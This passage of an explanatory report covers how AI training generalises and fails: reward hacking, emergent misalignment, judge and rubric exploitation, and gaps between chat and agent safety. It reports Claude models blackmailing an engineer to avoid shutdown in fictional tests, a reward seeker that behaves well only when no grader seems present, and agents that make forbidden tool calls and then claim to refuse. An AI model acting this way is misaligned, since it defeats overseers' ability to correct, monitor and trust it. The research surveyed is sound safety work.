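OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If the former Nerdy responses had become like all the others, goblin mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. But GPT-5.5, which launched without the personality, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the goblin-filled examples were still in its data. The Nerdy reward may also have been part of its training, because OpenAI doesn't say exactly when it removed that reward. The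 habit could therefore outlast the personality, but we can't tell from GPT-5.5 whether reused answers or direct transfer contributed more.

### Removing the habit

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples containing them. These changes address both parts of the loop, but the April account includes no results for a model trained after them. A word-list filter also cannot catch a tic that isn't on the list.

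The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added the instruction to Codex. The instruction discourages the model from mentioning creatures but doesn't change what it has learned. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin metaphors.

Zhao and colleagues tried to stop the spread during training. They trained the goblin habit under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and penalised KL divergence from the original model on answers written without a system prompt. An ordinary KL penalty applies under the same prompts as the training, so it also holds back the behaviour the developer wants there. With the new penalty, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in the smaller model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the larger one. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

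This may not work equally well for a personality trained by reinforcement learning. In a separate test on programming problems, the penalty cut the use of a grading loophole from 49.8% to 0.2% under the training prompt, while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. That is good when the behaviour is unwanted, but a developer who wants a nerdy assistant needs the rewarded style to survive under its training prompt, which the experiment did not test.

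### A harmless quirk or a general hazard

The goblin metaphors did little obvious harm, and OpenAI says a single one could be charming. The company found a plausible cause with fairly ordinary tools, retired the personality and changed its training. The case can therefore be seen as a minor style fault that shows monitoring can work. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI is pushing for less regulation while admitting that it's still learning how its models work.

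The case is a concern mainly because the same process could spread a habit that affects users' decisions. A reward meant for one setting appears to have changed answers in others, and reused answers could then have carried the change into a new model. About four months passed between the first count and Nerdy's retirement, and by the time OpenAI understood the problem, its next model was already in training.

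The spread of goblin metaphors is better evidence about biases that no part of training discourages than about harmful habits. Developers train assistants to avoid many kinds of harm, and that training may limit how easily harmful habits spread. Other researchers have found reward hacking that leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere, but the goblin case adds little evidence on that point.

The origin of the first goblin metaphors remains unexplained. A reward can only make a phrase more common if the model already writes it occasionally, and OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected guesses, including heavy training on programming problems. A commenter noted that "gremlin" is an old engineering word for a mysterious fault.

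The post also shows how easily a small test can miss such a habit. Its writer, who did not have OpenAI's explanation, gave five GPT models short prompts, ten times each. The models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* treats results like this as evidence against RLHF as the cause. But if a model uses a goblin metaphor in one answer out of 100, ten attempts will contain none about 90% of the time. Prompts that ask for a single word are even less likely to produce a metaphor.

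### Finding a less visible bias

"Goblin" is easy to search for and normally rare, so an increase stands out. OpenAI doesn't publish absolute rates, but suppose the word appeared in 0.1% of answers before GPT-5.1 and 0.275% afterwards, a rise of 175%. A standard statistical test would need about 9,600 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If nobody suspected that word, a program could compare 50,000 words at once. Avoiding false alarms would then require a much stricter threshold, but about 40,000 answers from each model would still be enough. Developers could therefore look for unknown verbal tics with fairly few answers, although they would have to separate them from harmless changes in vocabulary.

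Now suppose the bias is a tendency to recommend the more expensive of two products, and it rises by the same 0.175 percentage points, from 20% to 20.175% of relevant answers. Detecting that increase would take about 820,000 answers from each model. A word search couldn't identify these recommendations, so a person or another model would have to read every answer and decide which product it recommends. If the new model's writing style made that judge even slightly more likely to decide that an answer recommends the expensive product, the error could be larger than the increase itself.

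Someone would also have to think of checking product recommendations. OpenAI's audit of its rewards worked because OpenAI could sort answers by whether they contained two known words. Auditors looking for a subtler bias would need a similar way to sort answers, and the bias may not be concentrated in one personality, which would make the responsible reward harder to identify.

OpenAI has since described a method called "deployment simulation" that could help with part of this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model answer instead. This would let them compare the two models on the same realistic requests before launch, which is better than waiting for complaints, but they would still have to decide what to measure in the answers.

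## From short chats to long conversations and agent tasks

Developers can train and test an assistant on only a sample of the situations it will meet. Much of the safety training for earlier assistants used short chats. People now also hold very long conversations with assistants and use them as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that distribution shift during optimisation leads the reward model to misjudge answers its training data barely covered. In use, the policy can also receive prompts unlike any in its own training, which even a perfect reward model would not prevent.

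### Two policies that training cannot tell apart

The training objective is an average over the prompts in the training set. If two policies answer all of those prompts in the same way, they score the same, whatever they do with other prompts. Suppose the training set has harmless requests with and without tools, but harmful requests only in plain chat:

| Request | In the training set | Policy A | Policy B |
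|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain chat | Yes | Helps | Helps |
| Harmful, plain chat | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, with tools | Yes | Helps | Helps |
| Harmful, with tools | No | Refuses | Helps |

Policy A has learned to refuse harmful requests, and policy B to refuse them only when it has no tools. Both get the highest possible reward and would pass any test made up of the first three kinds of request. Collecting a million more examples of those kinds would not help tell the two policies apart.

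The policy a developer gets depends on how the model generalises, which depends partly on what the model learned earlier. Before the usual alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the values their developer wanted. Two models with identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

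It is hard to predict how far a trained behaviour will generalise. The goblin metaphors seem to have spread to prompts where training had not rewarded them, while a refusal that a developer wants everywhere may appear only on the kind of prompt used to train it. People trying to get around safeguards also look for prompts that the training did not cover.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged one such weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement of 26 August 2025 about users in emotional distress. At the time, a California couple, Maria and Matt Raine, were suing the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say ChatGPT assisted in his suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI's statement refers to recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises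 but names none, and its general admission cannot establish what happened in a particular conversation.

OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct people to professional help. These safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. OpenAI explains that in long conversations, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

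This wording can mislead, because the model has not unlearned anything. During a conversation, its prompt changes but its parameters don't. Each time the user writes, the model receives the whole earlier conversation with the new message at the end. After a hundred messages, that prompt may look nothing like the ones used in safety training. It also contains the model's own earlier replies, so if one of them went a little too far, the model is now continuing a conversation in which the assistant has already done so.

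Longer conversations would contain more failures even if the model's behaviour never changed. Suppose each reply to a sensitive message has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is 2.5% in a conversation with five such messages and 39% in one with 100.

Models can also get worse at using information as the text gets longer, whether or not the subject is sensitive. A model that overlooks a formatting instruction from the first message may overlook an early sign of distress for the same reason.

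A researcher could separate these explanations by placing the same sensitive message at the end of short and long conversations. If the failure rate is the same, long conversations are riskier only because they contain more replies. If it rises with length, the researcher could check whether an unrelated ability, such as following that formatting instruction, also declines. If both decline, the problem is probably a general weakness with long texts, but if only safety declines, the safety training has probably failed to generalise. Replacing the earlier messages with neutral ones of the same length would show whether length or content was responsible. OpenAI has published safety results for long conversations, but without a matching test of another ability.

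### OpenAI's later measurements

Two months after the statement, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October with help from more than 170 clinicians. To test the update, it wrote long conversations based on real situations, chosen because a model was likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations, but does not say whether the figure counts replies or whole conversations. If it counts replies, and failures are independent, a model that is 95% reliable would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in a conversation with 20 sensitive messages.

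OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for other difficult test sets. The scores show how often an automatic grader found no violation of OpenAI's policies:

| Test | August version of GPT-5 | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis, mania or delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

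The first two tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version, so that version's low scores could not have influenced the launch. OpenAI wrote the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Choosing such cases makes the tests sensitive to improvement but puts the older model at a disadvantage. The share of failures in the first row fell by about 90%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% fall for mental-health conversations in real traffic. The real-traffic figure is probably the better guide to what users experienced.

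Clinicians also found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of verdicts, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did.

Even a small failure rate matters at this scale. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, that would be about 750,000 people. These conversations are so rare among all messages that small changes in how OpenAI detects them can change its estimates considerably.

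*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes an update for requests that may look ordinary on their own but have a different meaning after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect the two, and gave it short notes about earlier safety-related messages, including some from separate conversations. Safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others.

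OpenAI gives no starting rates for these improvements. A 50% improvement could mean that safe answers rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The update also combined new training with the notes, so the results do not show whether ChatGPT had failed to detect the earlier signs or had detected them and responded badly.

OpenAI has also tried to rely less on any single model's behaviour. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced it would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This works only if an automatic system recognises that a conversation is sensitive. In its August statement, OpenAI said the classifiers it used to block content sometimes underestimated how serious it was.

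All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. They are good evidence that the company found a real weakness and reduced it, but weaker evidence about how often it still occurs.

### Safety training that worked in chat but not for agents

Besides being longer than chats, agent tasks involve actions, so a test that checks only an agent's words can miss what it does. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of this problem by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

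The researchers further trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where cheating was possible. The model learned to earn rewards without doing the work properly. In a related study from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom note that models that discovered such cheats went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

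The synthetic documents made the cheats easier to discover. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often a model would learn to cheat in ordinary training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied standard RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well again on tests that resembled chats but kept misbehaving on agent tasks. The training had produced something like policy B in the earlier table, and a developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

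Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting all worked in the study. Inoculation prompting means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this task. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating with permission is compatible with being a well-behaved assistant, so it doesn't learn to behave badly in general.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how complete such remedies are. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on bad examples, mostly insecure code that nobody had asked for, and tried several ways of preventing wider harm. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, like how to make money quickly, first in the usual form and then with cues from the training, such as a request to fill in a code template.

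| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat data | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 chat examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Give the insecure code a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

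Mixing in good data hid the misalignment from the usual tests without removing it. A simpler experiment shows that the cue for misaligned answers can be narrow. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and the poisonous ones were all for fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

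In the third row, chat training after the insecure code removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cues, which is more encouraging than the MacDiarmid study might suggest. The 0.41% is only about ten answers, mostly to two of the eight questions. But Dubiński and colleagues tested single answers rather than agent tasks, and their models learned the bad behaviour from examples rather than through reinforcement learning. Safety training may have more to undo when a model has found through its own attempts that cheating is rewarded.

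Inoculation prompting also had a weakness, in that the training prompt could later bring out misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a system prompt that told it to do so. When they tested it on open-ended questions with the same system prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. The first figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. A model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under similar but harmless system prompts, but harmless prompts did bring out misaligned answers in some of the other experiments.

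*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later Anthropic paper, describes another way a model's behavior can depend on context. Researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments where they knew cheating was possible. In simulations, the model took harmful actions to obtain rewards, but it behaved well in tests where nothing seemed to be grading it, so those tests alone would have missed its misconduct.

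### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The Anthropic models had learned to cheat before they were tested. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether five ordinary open models behave differently in chat than when they can act. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to a model twice, once in plain chat and once with tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program checked the tool calls against a list of 20 forbidden actions.

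The table covers 384 harmful requests per model under normal prompting. The last column follows from the overall rates that Gupta and colleagues report.

| Model | Refuses in chat | Unsafe tool call, if it refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if it did not refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
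| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

For Qwen3, a refusal in chat is a poor predictor of what the model will do with tools, since it lowers the chance of an unsafe action only from 62% to 52%. Command R looks the safest partly because it rarely used tools. It called one for 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for an explanation of the gap. In each model they found a direction in the internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is associated with refusing. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available. When one unsafe run and one safe run are picked at random, the signal is weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly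 because the model then called no tool at all. The weakened signal therefore explains only part of the gap.

The tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than the setting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses identical prompts in both settings and still reports substantially more violations when tools are available.

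Larger commercial models have shown the same split. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs, the model refused the request in its final message after it had already made the forbidden tool call, so a user who read only the message would think nothing had happened. Most of the prompts were designed to manipulate the model, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

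Instructions can narrow the gap. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the system prompt, the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking forbidden calls with rules outside the model. This reduced leaks of private data in all six models, although the models attempted forbidden calls as often as before. Such rules don't depend on how the model generalises, but they only block actions that someone has anticipated.

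### Whether broader training closes the gap

The best evidence on broader training is from Anthropic. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from other training, or the safety training had left a gap.

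They concluded that a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible, because the great majority of that training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of agents using tools. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour. Further reinforcement learning on safety tasks also reduced it, which suggests those tasks had not been rewarding it. But these improvements don't prove that the gap was the cause, since good training can also override bad behaviour learned in other training. The reinforcement-learning run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether coding or other tasks had contributed.

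To find out what kind of data helps, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests, involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Size, in tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the assistant acts well | About 30 million | 15% |
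| Similar scenarios, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good actions barely helped, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also gave reasons helped far more. The last row is the most surprising because it used plain chats without tools, in which the user faced the dilemma rather than the assistant. Chat training can therefore transfer to agent tasks, and the format of the data may matter less than whether the model learns why an action is wrong. The quality of the data also mattered. Misbehaviour was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

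Training on new prompts is of limited use if the reward model cannot recognise good answers to them. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF to select good examples from the agent scenarios. This worked even worse than the selection behind the 15% figure. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging proper behaviour in this setting.

Other additions had smaller or less certain effects. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning gave a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Anthropic's principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

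Training directly on scenarios like the tests is a poor way to close the gap, because it also makes the tests less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests without such training, so its score is better evidence of broad improvement.

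This still does not prove that the gap has closed. The tests cover a few situations, Anthropic ran them on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful actions in cases they did not test. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Broader data can make failures rarer on unfamiliar tasks, but each new use of agents can bring prompts and actions that the data does not cover.

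*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model for long-running tasks that failed in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model until it had added new tests and monitoring of whole task runs. This and other 2026 incidents with laboratories' agents cannot simply be attributed to preference tuning, because such agents also learn from other rewards and act with tools and permissions that their developers chose.

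## Replacing human comparisons with rules, AI judges and tests

Many of the failures described so far began with people's judgements about which of two answers was better. Developers can replace some of those judgements with written principles applied by an AI judge, lists of requirements, or automatic tests. Each avoids some human mistakes but introduces its own errors, which training can also amplify.

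### Written principles

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, developers start with a list of principles. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft in light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers then train it to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, an AI judge reads pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2022 work used AI judgements only for harmlessness and still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness.

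Developers can read a principle, change it and have the AI judge relabel the whole data set, whereas they can't tell exactly what a contractor was rewarding from his or her choice. The judge also doesn't get tired. But a principle that favours the more honest answer doesn't identify which answer is honest, and a judge that has learned a common misconception will keep repeating the error. As Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking, the reward then reflects another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

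OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents, the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, that set out how they want their assistants to behave. These contain priorities and reasons as well as prohibitions. Anthropic has had Claude rewrite training examples to fit its principles, which helped in the agent tests described in the last section. Developers can also turn a policy into small rules and reward an answer for each one it follows. For a refusal, one rule might check that the answer declines the request and another that it doesn't lecture the user. Outsiders can compare an assistant's behaviour with a public document, but they can't see how accurately the training rewards reflect that document.

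### What sways AI judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested how easily irrelevant changes sway AI judges. They gave seven language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026, pairs of answers in which one was meant to be better. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one, rewrote it in an emotional tone, or added an invented citation or a claim that most people preferred it. They also sent every original prompt twice, so they could subtract the verdicts that would have changed even without these edits.

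Some old biases have nearly disappeared. After subtracting changes expected by chance, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 out of 100 verdicts for the two 2024 judges, but at most 6 for any 2026 judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five 2026 judges marked them down, so padding the better answer made them more likely to choose the worse one. The newer reward models similarly undervalued long answers to maths problems. The 2026 judges reacted to emotional tone and citations at least as strongly as the 2024 judges did. On maths and science questions, the 2026 judges picked the better answer 94–98% of the time before the padding and emotional rewrites, and 77–84% afterwards.

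Some of that drop may not be bias. On these questions, both answers in a pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite may reduce. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible. Lukassen and colleagues had no human verdicts on the altered answers to settle this.

They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models are attractive for training, which needs huge numbers of judgements, because a typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. With four of the changes, the median model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts. A count of changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but a developer who used the probability as a reward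 would be training on them.

Adding more judges may not help much, because the typed models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts as each other. Judges may also favour answers from related models, which matters when a developer uses one of its own models as the judge. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that also read images tended to score their own answers higher. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), such preferences varied between models and did not always favour the judge's own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that a simple comparison can make quality look like favouritism, because a model from the judge's own family may have written the better answer.

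### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of requirements. A model grades each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the formula as

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Specific items leave less to a judge's taste than the question of which answer is better, and developers can see which ones an answer failed.

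Suppose someone who takes blood-pressure tablets asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is short and sound but doesn't mention the risk to the kidneys. The other is 800 words long and wrongly claims that taking ibuprofen with food stops it from raising blood pressure.

| Item | Weight | Short, sound answer | Long, misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | Met | Met |
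| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative | 2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | 1 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The grader applied the rubric correctly here, but the rubric has no item for false claims or unnecessary length. At $s=10$, training would multiply the odds of the misleading answer relative to the sound one by about 12.

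Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the grader's errors separately from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, three frontier models checked the rubric items that the grader had newly marked as met. The table shows the weighted share of these items that all three rejected.

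| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the later "improvements" with the weak grader were therefore probably grading errors. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the grader to about the same extent. The most common error, a third of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part item.

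A better grader didn't solve the second problem. On medical questions, the three frontier models picked the policy trained with the strong grader over the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they picked the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

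Mahmoud and colleagues had no human readers compare the finished answers. Since Lukassen and colleagues found that 2026 judges penalise padding, the frontier models may have scored the longer answers too low. That would not easily explain the lower scores for factual correctness, and incorrect claims also increased in a separate count as training went on. But the study does not test whether the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, which would require changing the weights and training again.

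Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more controlled experiment by adding a known bias to an AI judge. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They tried four features on two data sets, and the 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in successful answers.

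Training with an unaltered judge raised the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, which uses another AI judge, a policy trained on instruction-following with the bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for one trained without it. The researchers suspect that the second judge also rewarded self-praise. Because they chose the bias and its size, the results show how a policy can exploit a judge's flaw, but not how large the flaws in ordinary judges are.

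Several methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some items at each training step, so the list the policy trains on varies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. Repair seems more relevant to the ibuprofen example, because that rubric is missing an item and dropout cannot add it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without outside judges, when to stop training. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, the policy has stopped learning to meet the requirements unprompted. The measure followed the frontier models' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. But those scores used the same rubrics, so the measure can't reveal requirements missing from them.

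### Automatic tests

A maths checker compares the final answer with the correct one, and a coding test runs a program on chosen inputs. Flattery and a confident tone don't affect either result. A good test is more reliable than a hurried person at checking the property it measures.

The main weakness is everything the test ignores. Wang and colleagues' survey warns that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward for a sound derivation as for a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem soundly 5% of the time, reaches the right answer through invented reasoning 15% of the time, and is wrong in the remaining 80%. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, training at $s=5$ gives:

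| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 5% | 24% |
| Right answer, invented reasoning | 15% | 73% |
| Wrong answer | 80% | 3% |

Accuracy rises from 20% to 97%, and sound reasoning becomes more common too. But invented reasoning is still three times as common as sound reasoning, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who needs only the numerical answer is better off, but a student trying to learn the method may be worse off.

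In programming, a model can store the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Hidden tests make that harder, but they can still miss rare errors. A program that fails on 2% of inputs has a 67% chance of passing 20 random tests and about a 2% chance of passing 200. More such tests wouldn't check whether the code is readable or secure.

Developers can also reward individual reasoning steps, often using a model trained on people's judgements of those steps. This restores some of the missing information to the reward, but it also introduces the model's errors.

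### The gridworld study

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies imperfect rewards in small grid worlds that researchers designed in 2017 to test the safety of AI agents. A language model reads a text map and chooses to move up, down, left or right. In some of these worlds, a hidden score measures what the designers wanted, and the agent's visible reward measures it imperfectly. In Boat Race, for example, the agent should complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrow squares, so it can collect some by stepping back and forth.

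| Boat Race | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before reinforcement learning | −24.2 | −23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after reinforcement learning | About 22 | About 0 |

GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two squares, while the Qwen3 model completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao call the back-and-forth movement reward hacking, but it earned much less visible reward than completing laps. Their prompts also didn't state the goal or the reward, so the movement looks more like confusion about the task than an attempt to raise the reward. Telling another Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below 48.4.

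The same problem affects Absent Supervisor, where taking a shortcut incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The untrained models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. They scored better on the visible reward only because it omits the penalty when the supervisor is absent.

Reinforcement learning gives clearer evidence because it uses the visible reward to change the model. The trained Qwen2.5 models also moved back and forth in Boat Race, and earned nearly as much visible reward as Qwen3 had for completing laps, so the reward barely favored laps. The hidden score still rose from −23.1 to about 0, so by this measure training helped, though less than the visible reward alone would indicate.

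The models rarely or never tried the safer or better route, so training had few or no examples of it to reinforce. Finer-grained rewards, a longer record of past moves, prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for more random choices all failed to change this. In a different environment, some models learned to walk into water because drowning ended the episode early and avoided further penalties. The visible reward was the same as the hidden score in that environment, so the failure came from how the models explored, not from an error in the reward.

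In such simple worlds, researchers know the true score exactly, can repeat experiments easily, and can show that a remedy fails even in an easy case. But a coding agent has far more options than four moves, and usually receives a description of its task. Çağatan and Zhao leave tests on coding and tool-using agents to later work.

### The proxy-compression hypothesis

In an April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. Human goals have many parts, but an evaluator compresses them into a simple score, so very different answers can score the same. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards answers that score well but lack something the score ignores. If developers update the evaluator as the policy changes, the two can also develop the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens whether the score comes from people, an AI judge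 or a test.

The maths example supports part of this hypothesis. Compression gave sound and invented reasoning the same reward, so training left the ratio between them unchanged. But training favours the worse answer only if that answer scores higher, as in the ibuprofen example, or is easier for the model to learn.

Lost information is also harmless if nobody needs it. If a task requires only the product of two numbers, a checker that ignores everything else leaves little to exploit, provided the model can't tamper with it. The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for open-ended tasks, where the score always leaves something out. The hypothesis doesn't predict how much damage will follow. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a better grader greatly reduced exploitation, and two of Wang, Hao and colleagues' eight policies never found the flaw during training.

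### Prohibitions instead of preferences

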